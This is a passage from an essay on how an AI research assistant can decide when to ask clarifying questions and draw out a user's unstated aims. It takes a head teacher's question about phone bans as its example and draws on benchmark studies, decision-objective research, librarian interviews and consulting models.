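Researchers should still consider how easy a question is to answer. A question ten times as important is a poor choice if the chance of answering it is a hundred times smaller. In the streetlight model, each person who takes the safe 6 chooses correctly given what the others do. Hao and colleagues also acknowledge that having many researchers on one topic can be useful, because they check one another's results and turn them into practical solutions sooner.

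Easy questions can also lead to hard ones. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who mainly looks for the simplest case that mathematicians don't yet understand and treats solving problems as secondary. Such a case shows where their understanding breaks down. In biology, Stoeger and colleagues found that papers reporting new human genes were especially likely to cite work on the genes of other species. Mice and fruit flies are convenient to study, and work on them led researchers to human genes they might otherwise have found much later. But the same convenience delayed some of the breakthroughs that Hoelzemann and colleagues studied, so whether it helps depends on where the easy work leads.

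Scientists can wait longer for an answer than the head teacher can. Even if research on exam results eventually led to a good theory of bullying, it wouldn't do so before she has to answer the parents. An assistant can still start with an easier question if it can explain how the answer bears on hers. For example, studies of bullying during school hours are easier to run than studies that follow pupils home, and unlike more studies of exam marks, they would tell her part of what she needs to know.

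### Comparing what the sources measure with what the user needs

An assistant can tell the user how decades of research have been uneven, though it can't correct that. Before it searches, it should write down what the user needs to know, in the same terms as an estimand, and then note what each source actually measured.

| What the head teacher needs to know about | What the 40 studies measured |
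|---|---|
| Bullying or distress | 9 studies; the other 31 measured only exam results |
| The whole day, including evenings | 2 of the 9 |
| Pupils aged eleven to thirteen | 4 of the 9, but neither of the 2 that covered evenings |
| A ban compared with an anti-bullying programme | None |

Without this comparison, the assistant would be tempted to write mostly about the 31 studies, since they offer the most to summarise and cite. The most useful finding might instead be that only two of the 40 studies followed bullying into the evening, and neither included children as young as those in the letters. That finding belongs near the top of the report because it limits what the head teacher can promise the parents, and readers would take it for a routine caveat if it appeared in a list of limitations at the end.

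Before reporting the gap, the assistant should search again for studies that would fill it. Researchers may use another term, such as "peer victimisation", or the relevant work may be in public health instead of education. A study of exam results may also have asked pupils about bullying but left this out of the abstract, just as most of the genes were left out of abstracts. If a second search finds nothing, the assistant should report the gap and say where it looked.

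It also has to word the gap carefully, because a reader in a hurry could easily misread "No study compared a ban with an anti-bullying programme" as meaning that the two work equally well. A gap also doesn't prove that the missing question is important, since researchers sometimes neglect a question because it isn't worth asking. Here the parents' letters show that the question matters, and the head teacher can see from the gap where the literature can't help and she will have to ask her own pupils.

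## Deciding whether to ask, assume or cover several readings

The head teacher knows things about her request that the assistant can't find by searching, just as the pupils know things about the bullying that aren't in any study. If the assistant is unsure what she means, it has to decide whether to interrupt her to ask.

Suppose the assistant thinks that by "ban" she probably means phones in lockers all day, but she might mean a ban during lessons only. It has four options:

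- **Proceed** on the likeliest reading and write about whole-day bans without comment.
- **State the assumption** by writing the same report with an opening line that limits it to whole-day bans.
- **Cover both** kinds of ban in less depth.
- **Ask** her which kind she means, and wait.

Wen and colleagues found that research agents mostly assume one reading. They are right to when nearly everyone who types this request means a whole-day ban, because asking would waste the user's time. Covering both readings works only if the report labels them, because otherwise it looks as if it has drifted off topic. It should begin by telling the user that "ban" has two meanings and which part deals with each.

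### What a search can settle

The assistant should first work out which uncertainties the user has to resolve, and only then consider asking. Wen and colleagues describe this as an underexplored problem for agents on long tasks.

| What is unclear | What could settle it |
|---|---|
| Which exams pupils take at sixteen in her country | A search |
| Whether the two kinds of ban have different effects | A search |
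| The school's present rules on phones | The school's website, if the assistant knows which school it is |
| Which kind of ban she is considering | Only the head teacher |
| Why she wants to know | Only the head teacher |

The second row is easy to overlook. A search can't reveal which ban she meant, but it might show that both kinds have much the same effect, and then the assistant no longer needs to ask.

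Coding agents have a similar problem, because some missing details are in the code and others only the user knows. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o shorten 500 detailed bug reports until important details were missing. Six models tried to fix the bugs from the full reports, from the short ones, and from the short ones with a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions. Being able to ask improved every model's performance, by up to 74%. With this help, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of its performance with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 54%.

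The instructions in that test required the models to ask questions, because they seldom did otherwise. In a second test, the models received either a full or a shortened report and decided whether to ask. When the instructions merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to ask any on 44% of the shortened reports. When the instructions described questions as critical to success, that fell to 18%, and it asked needlessly on only 3% of the full reports. With the same encouragement, Llama 3.1 asked questions on almost every report, including 93% of the full ones, while Qwen 3 Coder never asked. Encouraging an agent to ask more therefore doesn't ensure that it can tell when a question is needed.

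The Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and asked only for what they couldn't find. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged about four questions per fault and Qwen about six, but they gained similar amounts of information. Qwen sometimes asked which files to change and then searched for them anyway. It fixed slightly fewer faults when it had been told which files to change (52%) than when it hadn't (55%).

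All six models date from 2024 or 2025, and the shortened reports left out more detail, such as error messages and snippets of code, than real users usually do. A coding agent can also test some of its guesses by running the program, but a research agent has no equivalent test for a guess about why the head teacher asked.

### A rule for when to ask

Let *p* be the probability that the likeliest reading is right. Let *V* be the value of a report that matches what the user meant, *v* the value of one that doesn't, and *c* the cost of asking, including her time and the delay. If the assistant proceeds, the expected value is

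*pV* + (1 − *p*)*v*.

If it asks and the reply settles the matter, she gets a matching report at the cost of one question, which is worth *V* − *c*. Asking is therefore better when

(1 − *p*)(*V* − *v*) > *c*.

The left side is the chance of a misreading multiplied by the harm it would do. The assistant shouldn't ask if it is nearly certain what she means, or if both readings would lead to almost the same report.

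Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 60% chance the head teacher means a whole-day ban. A report on the kind of ban she means is worth 10 to her, and a report on the other kind is worth 2. Asking her which she means subtracts 1 from the report's value. A report that covers both kinds is worth 7 whichever she means.

| Option | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 | 6.8 |
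| Cover both | 7 either way | 7 |
| Ask | 10 − 1 | 9 |

Asking is better than proceeding when *p* is below 0.875. At 0.875, the expected loss from a misreading (0.125 × 8 = 1) equals the loss from asking. If the assistant can't reach her, covering both readings is better than proceeding when *p* is below 0.625.

If replies settle the matter only three times in four, and the assistant covers both readings otherwise, asking is worth 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 7 − 1 = 8.25. That is still the best of the three options, although proceeding is now better once *p* passes about 0.78. If fewer than one reply in three would settle the matter, the assistant should cover both readings without asking.

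The value of stating an assumption depends on whether she reads it and how much a second attempt would inconvenience her. Suppose she always notices a wrong assumption and has the assistant start again, and the wasted wait subtracts 4 from the answer's value of 10. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6 = 8.4, which is lower than the value of asking. If the wasted wait reduces the value by only 2, the expected value rises to 9.2, which is higher than that of asking. If she never notices the statement, it is worth no more than proceeding in silence. Stated assumptions therefore suit quick tasks and attentive readers, although we can't tell from the scores in Wen and colleagues' test how much they help in practice.

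A mismatched report can also do harm. For example, she might send parents a confident letter based on evidence about the wrong kind of ban. In that case *v* could be −5, and the assistant should ask unless it is more than 93% sure of its reading.

### What the rule leaves out

The two probabilities in the example, 0.6 and 0.4, add up to 1, so they leave no room for the possibility that she needs to know about bullying. If she does, a report on exam results might be worth only 1 to her whichever ban it covers, and asking about lockers first would reduce that to 0, instead of the 9 calculated under the rule. The assistant could set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but it has no good way to decide how much. A question that offers only the two kinds of ban is also unlikely to reveal the third possibility.

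The rule also treats *p* as known, but *p* is the assistant's own estimate. An assistant that is 95% confident when it should be 60% confident will proceed every time, and the formula will appear to justify that choice.

The rule also doesn't allow for a user who hasn't made up her mind. If the head teacher replies that she isn't sure which ban she means, she may be choosing between them. If so, she needs a report that compares the two, and covering both is worth more than the value of 7 it had as a compromise.

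Finally, *c* isn't fixed. A second question will probably annoy her more than the first, and a fifth may make her give up.

### What questions add to deep research

Feng, Huang and colleagues (*IDRBench*, 2026) measured the benefits and drawbacks of asking the user questions during deep research. They took 100 requests from DeepResearch Bench, half in English and half in Chinese, each with an existing report, and had a model shorten the requests by between 10% and 90%. Seven models answered the shortened requests with and without the option to ask questions. With that option, a model could have up to five exchanges with a simulated user: one while planning, three during the research and one before writing. The simulated user could see the existing report but had instructions to give only general guidance. The score, out of 100, averages five measures of how closely the new report matches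 the existing one.

Asking raised the average score by 6.39 points, and every model improved.

| Model | Score without asking | Gain from asking | Exchanges per report | Change in cost per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.6 | 3.4 | 1.3 | +$0.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5 | 5.0 | 1.9 | +$1.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.5 | 6.4 | 3.4 | +$0.36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.4 | 5.3 | 2.7 | +$0.04 |
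| Grok 4.1 Fast | 67.6 | 8.0 | 1.1 | +$0.08 |
| Qwen3-235B | 64.0 | 5.7 | 3.1 | −$0.01 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.8 | 11.0 | 4.6 | +$0.01 |

Models that asked more questions did not reliably gain more. Grok gained 8 points from about one exchange per report, while Gemini had more than three exchanges per report and gained less. Asking added a few cents to the cost for some models, but it more than doubled the price of a report from Claude.

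The average also includes some losses. Asking improved the score in 74.4% of cases, made little difference in 5.7% and lowered it in 19.9%. The rule above doesn't account for this risk because it assumes that a reply can never make a report worse. Some of the losses and gains are probably due to chance, since an agent's second attempt can be better or worse even without asking. The study's margins of error don't account for this variation. Losses could also occur when an agent asks about something minor and then gives the reply too much weight.

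The test favors asking, because the simulated user answered with the help of the same report that was used as the target for scoring. Real users have no finished report to consult. In a check with two people answering its questions on ten of the tasks, Gemini's score rose from 71.3 to 76.8, compared with 78.4 when the simulated user answered. That is encouraging, but ten tasks are very few, and the score doesn't measure whether a report is accurate.

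### Users who misspeak or change their minds

IDRBench's simulated user has a fixed target and unlimited patience within the five exchanges. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) makes the user more difficult. Its benchmark, Drift-Bench++, adapts existing tests of shopping and customer-service agents so that the opening request misrepresents what the user wants. The request might omit a requirement, rest on a false belief or describe something obscurely. The user may also change her mind without saying so, sometimes because the agent's question made her reconsider. Each question uses up some of her patience, and a proposal she rejects uses up more. When she has too little left for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows.

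Zhang and colleagues compared an agent that never asks with seven published clarification methods, all running on the same model. The table shows how often each completed the task the user had in mind.

| Type of task | Never asks | Seven methods, worst to best |
|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 52.5% | 45.6% to 56.0% |
| Retail customer service | 49.9% | 62.3% to 70.2% |
| Airline customer service | 46.6% | 51.1% to 59.0% |

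Asking helped most in retail customer service. In shopping, even the best method gained only about three points, and one method, Belief Graph, did worse than never asking. The paper's statement that asking "consistently improves performance" is therefore too strong. The airline results varied by several points from run to run, so small differences there are unreliable.

Sophisticated methods had little advantage over simple ones. Just Ask, the simplest of the seven, succeeded in 67.6% of retail tasks, within three points of the best. In shopping, only 29% to 39% of the seven methods' questions concerned a requirement that was still hidden, and the rest used up patience without any benefit.

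Asking was especially useful after the user changed her mind. In retail tasks where this happened, the agent that never asked succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 59% for the best of the seven methods.

Zhang and colleagues examined 16,596 sessions from a working agent platform over ten weeks. They counted a mismatch between the request and what the user wanted only when two judges agreed, and found one in 23.7% of sessions. Those sessions needed more actions from the agent and received lower ratings. If mismatches were equally common in research requests, an agent that asked every time would interrupt about three users needlessly for each one who needed the question.

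### How often a deployed agent asks

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, according to a comparison of 500,000 sessions in the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). Claude Code also asks more often than users interrupt it. The software company Cosmic reports that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code asks questions in 16.4% of turns and users interrupt in 7.1%, where a turn is one stretch of work by the agent.

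Claude Code stopped to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of these cases and to clarify a vague or incomplete request in only 13%. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), which suggests that the agent often carried on without information the user could have given it.

Asking more questions on harder tasks roughly follows the rule, since hard tasks tend to have more possible readings and more at stake. But Anthropic cautions that Claude may be asking unnecessary questions or stopping at the wrong moments, and Claude itself classified the reasons for stopping. Questions also cause little delay in this setting, because the median turn lasts about 45 seconds and the user is often still watching. During a long research run, a question may wait longer for an answer because the user may have gone into a meeting.

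### What research products do before they start

The makers' own pages describe several approaches.

| Product | Before the research starts |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT deep research | May ask questions, then shows a plan the user can edit |
| Gemini app | Shows a plan, with buttons to edit it or start the research |
| Gemini agent for developers | Starts at once, unless the developer turns on planning |
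| Microsoft Researcher | May ask questions |
| Claude's research mode | Starts when the user submits a question |

Microsoft presents the questions as the user's chance to steer the report. Anthropic's *Use research on Claude* mentions neither questions nor a plan, though Claude may still ask. Google's *6 tips to get the most out of Gemini Deep Research* advises Gemini app users not to labour over the first prompt, since they can change the plan before work begins. This advice is reasonable when details are missing, but riskier when the request is misframed.

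A plan takes less effort from the user than a question if she doesn't have to reply. TechFinitive's *ChatGPT Deep Research just got a lot more useful for businesses* reports that ChatGPT's start button counts down from 60 seconds, then starts the research if the user changes nothing. The plan then works as an assumption stated before the research instead of after it. A user who is watching can correct the plan before she loses any time, but if she looks away for a minute, her silence counts as approval of a plan she hasn't read.

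The early warning is more useful when the research is slow, because a wrong assumption then takes longer to correct afterwards. Google's *Use Deep Research in Gemini Apps* gives the usual wait as five to ten minutes, and longer for complex reports.

### When to ask

Before the run starts, the user is most likely to be present and the agent has no work to throw away. IDRBench also provides some evidence for asking early, from a test on 30 of its tasks in which two models could ask either at only one stage or at all of them.

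| When the agent could ask | Gain for Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gain for Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|
| While planning (1 exchange) | 2.1 | 8.8 |
| During research (up to 3) | 1.6 | 4.2 |
| Before writing (1) | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| At all stages (up to 5) | 4.7 | 9.7 |

Both models did best when they could ask questions throughout the task. When they could ask at only one stage, both did best with planning, even though the research stage allowed three times as many exchanges. The difference between those two stages is too small to mean much on 30 tasks for Gemini, but it is larger for Llama.

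A quick search before the assistant asks its first question can make that question unnecessary or more precise. If the search takes effort *s* and has a probability *q* of making the question unnecessary, it is worth doing when *qc* > *s*, even if it never makes a question more precise. In the head teacher's case, the assistant might find within a minute that studies separate whole-day bans from lesson-only bans and report different effects. It could then tell her why it needs to know which she means.

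Su and Cardie found that models were less likely to ask once they had passages to read, so the agent should write down what it is unsure about before it searches, then check whether the search settled it. The search also has to be short enough that she is still there to answer.

Some ambiguities appear only after the research has started, as in DiscoBench, where an agent discovers halfway through that two video games fit the description. A checkpoint during the run can deal with such ambiguities. *InterDeepResearch*, a 2026 design for interactive research, is meant to let users pause the work, add requirements and redirect it without starting again. While research is running in ChatGPT, users can change its focus and the sources it can use.

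Changing direction partway through is also risky, because earlier work can keep steering the agent towards the old question. *SteerSearch* (2026) tested this by giving two models new questions in the middle of a response. Its usual method removes the earlier reasoning and completed answers before the model continues. Keeping only the reasoning lowered the two models' scores by 1 and 2 percentage points, and keeping both lowered them by 2.8 and 7.5. If the head teacher interrupts to explain that the parents are worried about bullying, the agent should discard its draft conclusions about exam results and keep only the sources that also measured bullying.

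An agent can sometimes keep working while it waits for an answer. It could ask her which kind of ban she means and continue with work that both readings need, such as finding studies that describe their schools' rules clearly. If she hasn't replied by the time the two readings require different work, it can cover both.

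## Asking questions that bring out what was left unsaid

Once the assistant decides to ask, the obvious question for the head teacher is what she hopes to achieve. She would probably answer honestly but leave a lot out. In experiments, people who listed their aims for an important personal decision missed about half of the aims they later called relevant, and the missing aims mattered to them almost as much as those they had listed.

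### What people leave off their own lists

In *Generating Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008) asked MBA students to imagine they hadn't yet chosen a business school and to list every objective relevant to the choice. The students then read a master list of 28 possible objectives, such as location and personal growth, and ticked the ones that mattered to them. They matched the ticked items to the objectives they had written, and any ticked item without a match counted as missed.

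The 62 students who completed the task listed 7.4 objectives on average, then ticked 13.6, including 7.6 they had not listed. They also ranked their most important objectives, and 71% had not listed at least one of their own top five. The most important one was missing from the lists of 10%. These students had recently made the same choice in real life.

In a second study, 70 executive MBA students ranked their objectives a week later, when they were less likely to remember which ones they had thought of themselves. This time 79% had missed one of their top five, and 35% had missed the one they ranked first.

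The third study involved 28 students who were choosing a summer internship. They had a week to think, a reminder partway through and encouragement to consult other people. They still missed, on average, 7.9 of the 14.8 objectives they ticked, so giving the head teacher more time might not help much.

Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate Software, which he began working with in 1995 while its parent company was assembling it from about a dozen acquired firms. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with topics such as customers and shareholders, and sent them written lists to correct. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named only 14 (36%). The group later agreed that the combined list described what the company wanted. But people may agree to a list in a meeting more readily than they would tick each item alone, so the 36%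 figure could overstate how much each executive had overlooked.

### Whether the list simply invites ticking

Students may have ticked some objectives just for show, since there is no downside to agreeing that a school should offer personal growth, and ticking very few boxes might look careless. Bond and colleagues reply that the students were anonymous and would be unlikely to rate items as important afterwards if they had ticked them for show. In the internship study, students rated the importance of the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 on average, compared with 7.4 for the ones they had listed.

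The team also added two test items to the ratings. Better communication skills, which only five students had ticked, scored 4.7. Mentoring other employees, an objective no student had mentioned, scored 2.9, so the students were not giving high marks to everything.

These checks resolve only part of the objection. The mentoring item appeared at the rating stage and not on the master list, so we don't know how many students would have ticked it. The list may also have created some preferences instead of revealing them. A student who had never thought about meeting interesting people could read the phrase, find it appealing and sincerely rate it highly.

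The counts also depend on how finely the list divides things. The internship list, for example, had separate entries for improving a résumé and for becoming more attractive to employers. But the students matched items generously (one matched "an enjoyable environment" to making networking contacts), which made their own lists look more complete than they were. The rankings are harder to dismiss, because many people failed to write down items they themselves ranked near the top.

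Bond and colleagues have no direct evidence that a longer list leads to a better decision. But in a research request, a single omission can misdirect the report. If asked for her aims, the head teacher might mention results, concentration in lessons and the cost of lockers, but leave out the parents' letters.

### What helps people remember more

In *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) first looked at why people miss some of their objectives. They had students list their objectives for buying a poster, showed them a longer list and asked why they had missed so many. About half said their thinking had been too narrow, and a third said they hadn't thought hard enough.

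The business-school students in the first study also thought narrowly. The team sorted the objectives into four topics and compared the students' lists with what the students would have written if they had remembered every topic equally well. On the topic they covered best, students listed 2.6 objectives instead of the expected 1.8. On the topic they covered worst, they listed 0.6 instead of 1.4. Similarly, a head teacher who starts with learning may think of several more aims about learning and none about safety.

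In one experiment on possible remedies, the team then asked 158 MBA students to list their objectives on a page with blank lines, a page that began with four examples, or a page divided into categories such as personal costs and professional benefits. Students given blank lines missed 7.9 relevant objectives on average, and those given examples missed 10.8. Students given categories wrote the longest lists but also missed 7.9, so they seem to have described their aims in more detail without identifying more distinct ones.

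The examples may have made the result worse because they varied little. Three of the four were the school's reputation, its ranking and the reputation of its faculty.

A larger experiment tested what to say after someone has finished a first list. The 295 students listed an average of 6.4 objectives for an internship, and each then received one of six instructions. All but the first included a warning that people typically list less than half of their significant objectives at first, and that most can add more without much effort.

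| Instruction after the first list | Objectives added, on average | Students who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add any you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| Warning, then add any more | 2.77 | 88% |
| Warning, then add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| Warning, then add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| Warning, then add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| Warning, then add any more under four category names | 3.56 | 81% |

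The plain request to review, which is close to asking "Anything else?", helped very little. The warning accounted for most of the improvement, and students added more objectives when the target was higher. They rated the added objectives as highly as their original ones, so they don't seem to have been padding their lists to reach the target. Category names added slightly more than the warning alone, but the difference could be due to chance.

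Nobody compared examples with warnings directly, since students saw examples before they started and warnings after they finished. The results still support giving people a second attempt and a reason to believe something is missing.

### When to offer options

An assistant might add examples to make its question easier to answer: "Which outcomes matter to you, such as exam results, attendance or concentration?" All three are about learning, much as the business-school examples were mostly about reputation. The head teacher would probably choose one and carry on, and her answer would seem to confirm that her concern was learning when it was something else.

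A ready-made list is still useful later, because people recognise many aims that they fail to recall. Bond and colleagues advise people to write their own list first and consult a ready-made one afterwards. They thought such a list was unlikely to exist for most individual decisions, but a language model can now draft one in seconds. The assistant could ask the head teacher an open question, warn her that people usually leave things out, and only then show her a varied list that includes bullying, staff time and parents' trust.

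Offering options in a question does less harm when the user already knows the answer and the assistant only has to find out which option they mean, such as a whole-day or a lesson-only ban.

### What librarians try to find out

Taylor's librarians tried to find out five things, which he called filters:

1. what the subject is and where its limits lie;
2. why the person wants the information;
3. who the person is, including their background and position;
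4. how the request fits the way the library organises its material;
5. what kind of answer the person will accept.

One librarian, who had worked in radio engineering, recalled a man who asked about "contact terminals". The librarian asked whether he meant the spring terminals used in plugs and jacks. The man said no and mentioned binding posts. The librarian then suggested soldered terminals, and the man explained that he meant the wrapped type. The wrong guesses helped because he knew which terminal he wanted and could correct them.

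Taylor thought the second filter, the person's motive, was probably the most critical. He observed that people often can't define what they want, but they can discuss why they need it. One request for an address in a directory turned into a search on molds, and a request to check whether a certain place existed turned into a search on rat repellents. Asking for more detail about the address or the place would not have led the librarians to either subject.

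The third filter matters when one person asks on behalf of another. A librarian described a competent researcher who was carrying a request from a vice president and might not know the reason for it. The librarian had to bring the vice president into the conversation without embarrassing the researcher. An assistant helping the deputy would have the same problem, and could suggest a question for the deputy to ask the head teacher.

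Taylor proposed that a computer program like ELIZA, an early chatbot, might ask users, "What do you intend to do with this information?" He thought the question could help them think through their request even if the machine could do little with the reply.

Taylor didn't test whether the librarians' questions led to better answers. In *Communication is the Key Skill for Reference Librarians*, Pikas (2007) recommends that librarians reread Taylor's study every year, but finds that it gives too little detail about how he chose his interviewees and analysed their answers for anyone to judge its validity.

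Later writers paid more attention to wording. In 1986 Brenda Dervin and Patricia Dewdney recommended *neutral questions*, which are open questions about the situation behind a request, what the person is missing, and how they hope to use the answer. "What happened that made you look into this?" is neutral, but "Is this for a policy review?" assumes a purpose. Dewdney and Gillian Michell later examined why a bare "Why do you want to know?" can cause offence. It may sound like a demand to justify the request, and explaining the reason for asking makes the question easier to accept.

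Researchers disagree about how often reference desks succeed. In 1986 Peter Hernon and Charles McClure popularised a "55 percent rule", based on tests in which people posing as library users received correct answers to about 55% of their questions. Critics objected that the tests relied heavily on short factual questions, which are only part of a librarian's work. In 2002 John Richardson reported that, in experts' judgment, librarians recommended an accurate source or strategy about 90% of the time. Neither figure measures how often librarians discovered a purpose that the user hadn't mentioned.

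### How well AI models interview people

*REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can uncover what a client has left unsaid. Its test contains 101 requests for websites. A typical request might ask for a site that searches for stocks and produces reports, without saying how the search should work or what the reports should contain. Annotators recorded 632 missing details and sorted them into interaction, content and visual style.

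The model being tested asks one question at a time, for up to 20 turns, and decides when to stop. A simulated user knows the missing details but reveals them only when asked a relevant question. Seven models took the test twice, once asking questions directly and once reasoning step by step before each question.

| Model | Turns, asking directly | Details uncovered, asking directly | Details uncovered, reasoning first |
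|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 11.4 | 32% | 19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 | 19% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 3.9 | 15% | 20% |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.0 | 13% | 11% |
| Qwen3 235B | 4.2 | 13% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.8 | 11% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.4 | 8% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 used almost every turn available but uncovered only 13% of the details, so taking many turns wasn't enough on its own. When they reasoned first, all seven models asked useful questions earlier, but they didn't reliably uncover more details, partly because some of them also stopped sooner.

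None of the models uncovered more than about 1% of the user's style preferences, although the simulated user would have answered a simple question about colours or layout. The nearest equivalent in research is the form of the report. The head teacher may need one page she can adapt for parents, and an assistant that asks only about the topic won't find that out.

These scores don't carry over directly to research requests. The test covers only websites, and all seven models are now well behind the best available. The simulated user never volunteers anything, whereas the head teacher might mention the letters while answering a question about something else. To check the simulation, Jin and colleagues replayed 33 interviews in which people had played the client, and the simulated user usually revealed details at the same points as those people had (a kappa of 0.73). A sensible question gets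 no credit if it asks about a detail the annotators hadn't listed. More importantly, each opening request already states the site's main purpose, so this test, like UNDERSPEC-DR, doesn't cover misframed requests.

In an earlier study, *LLMREI* (Korn, Gorsch and Vogelsang, 2025), GPT-4o conducted 33 interviews about planned software with people playing clients. It drew out up to 73.7% of the requirements and made about as many mistakes as human interviewers. The 73.7% isn't comparable with the 32% above because it covers all the requirements, including any that the interviewees would have mentioned unprompted. During development, the model sometimes overwhelmed people by asking several questions at once, so Korn and colleagues told it to ask one at a time, or two if they concerned the same topic.

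### Follow-up questions and interviewers' mistakes

The first reply often contains a clue that a good interviewer would follow up. Shen, Singhal and Breaux (2025), in *Requirements Elicitation Follow-Up Question Generation*, compared GPT-4o's follow-up questions with those of trained human interviewers, using conversations about how people find apartments, restaurants, hiking trails and clinics. Raters saw no significant difference in how relevant or clear the questions were, or in how informative a reply they would encourage.

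The team then compiled a list of 14 mistakes from earlier research on interviewing. Five of them are failures to follow up:

- leaving an unstated assumption unexamined;
- not looking for alternatives;
- accepting an unclear statement;
- accepting a contradictory statement;
- not drawing out what the other person knows but hasn't said.

The other nine concern wording. A question can be too generic, too long, full of jargon, too technical, or unsuited to the person answering. It can ask for a solution, mix several kinds of requirement, have more than one meaning, or be too vague to mean anything.

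Several of these apply to the head teacher. If the assistant asks her "What sort of ban would work best?", it is asking for the solution she came to it to find. If she replies that she wants better results "so that parents are happier", she is assuming that better results would make them happier. The assistant should ask what the parents are unhappy about before moving on to age groups.

When GPT-4o and a human analyst each wrote questions to avoid a particular mistake, raters preferred the model's question in 87 of 128 pairs. This is promising for an old model, but all the human questions came from one analyst, and the raters were members of the public with no training in interviewing. The raters judged only the wording. Nobody put the questions to an interviewee, so the study doesn't show which ones would have brought out more.

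Avoiding all 14 mistakes at once was harder. In a small side test, only one of 30 questions did so, by GPT-4o's own assessment. The most common mistake, found in 22 of the 30, was not looking for alternatives, which requirements engineers do by asking "how else?"

### Giving the interviewer a map

*From Chat to Interview* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) later compared these approaches on the same website test. GPT-5.1 uncovered 13% of the missing details by itself, 39% with Korn and colleagues' three-sentence instruction to act like a real interviewer, and 52% with guidance based on the list of mistakes. The low scores in the original test were therefore partly due to how little direction the models had.

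The study's own system, OntoAgent, gives the model a tree of topics to cover. For a website, one branch might run from interaction to search to sorting rules. The tree alone raised GPT-5.1's score from 13% to 41%. The score reached 69% when the system also started with the topics closest to the request, reordered them after each reply and dropped branches the user had ruled out. The system also uncovered 55% of the style preferences.

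The test suited OntoAgent because the top level of its tree had the same three headings that the test uses to sort missing details. The system also filled in the rest of the tree from other website descriptions in the collection the test is based on. In a separate trial, six people playing clients rated OntoAgent above the alternatives, but that is a very small group.

The tree probably helps in much the same way as a second attempt with category names, by moving the questions to topics that would otherwise never come up. A research assistant could use a shorter tree with branches for the decision, the people affected, the alternatives, the time available and the form of the answer. The assistant would have to allow for topics outside the tree, since a tree built from earlier requests about phones and exams might have no branch for bullying.

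### Question forms for research requests

No study here tested these forms on real research requests, so the evidence in the table comes from neighbouring settings.

| Purpose of the question | Version for the head teacher | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Find out what led to the request | "What happened that made you look into phones?" | Dervin and Dewdney's advice to librarians |
| Find out how she will use the answer, and say why you are asking | "So that I look for the right studies, what will this help you decide?" | Taylor's librarians saw motive as critical; Dewdney and Michell on bare "why" questions |
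| Bring out aims she hasn't mentioned | "People usually leave out about half of what matters to them. Can you think of three more things?" | Students added 3.08 objectives, against 0.55 after a plain request to review (Bond and colleagues) |
| Reach topics she hasn't considered | "Is there anything to do with pupils' safety, parents or staff?" | A tree of topics raised a model's score from 13% to 41% (Jin and colleagues) |
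| Look for alternatives | "What else could the school do, besides a ban?" | A common omission in Shen and colleagues' side test |
| Settle an ambiguous word | "Do you mean all day, or only during lessons?" | The librarian's guesses about contact terminals |
| Find out what form the answer should take | "Who will read this, and how long should it be?" | Taylor's fifth filter; models almost never uncovered style preferences |

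The assistant should ask these one at a time and skip any that an earlier reply has answered. The first is the best one to start with because the head teacher only has to remember that some parents wrote to her. She doesn't need to know what research exists or to have worked out her aims.

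## What consultants do when the client has stated the wrong problem

The head teacher's replies may show that exam results have little to do with her problem. The assistant then has to decide whether to tell her, since she asked for research and not for an opinion of her question. Consultants often face the same decision, and how far they can go in questioning the stated problem depends on the kind of help the client thinks she is getting.

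### Three ways of helping a client

In 1965 the psychologist Edgar Schein began working with the top managers of a young technology company, who wanted to communicate better and become a more effective team. He sat in on their weekly meetings, where they interrupted, shouted and blamed one another. Whenever he pointed this out, they thanked him, looked ashamed and carried on as before. After many months he realised that they were trying to choose technologies and products in an industry where nobody knew what would work, and that they tested ideas by fighting over them. He stopped correcting their manners and, when someone was interrupted, restated the idea and wrote it on a flipchart before it got lost. The managers told him that now he was really helping.

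Schein had spent those months working on the request as they had worded it. He tells the story in *A General Philosophy of Helping*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article that describes three models of consulting.

As an *expert*, the consultant supplies information the client asks for. This works if the consultant has the information and the client has identified the real problem, described it accurately and thought about what asking might lead to. Clients easily overlook these consequences. A staff survey, for instance, can raise expectations that the manager isn't ready to meet, and pupils who filled in a survey about bullying would expect the head teacher to act.

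As a *doctor*, the consultant investigates, diagnoses the problem and prescribes a cure. The client doesn't need to know what is wrong, but must point to the right area and disclose enough for a good diagnosis. Schein found that grateful clients exaggerated their problems and resentful ones denied them. The client also has to accept the diagnosis and act on it, but many file the report instead.

In *process consultation*, Schein's own approach, the consultant and the client work out the problem together. Schein assumes that clients often know something is wrong without knowing what, and that only they can tell which remedies would suit their organisation. He begins by asking what is happening, then why, then what the client has tried, and he offers his own ideas as possibilities to consider. He recommends starting every job this way, because a consultant can't yet tell which kind of help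 the client needs. But he warns against withholding expertise from a client who is about to make a mistake.

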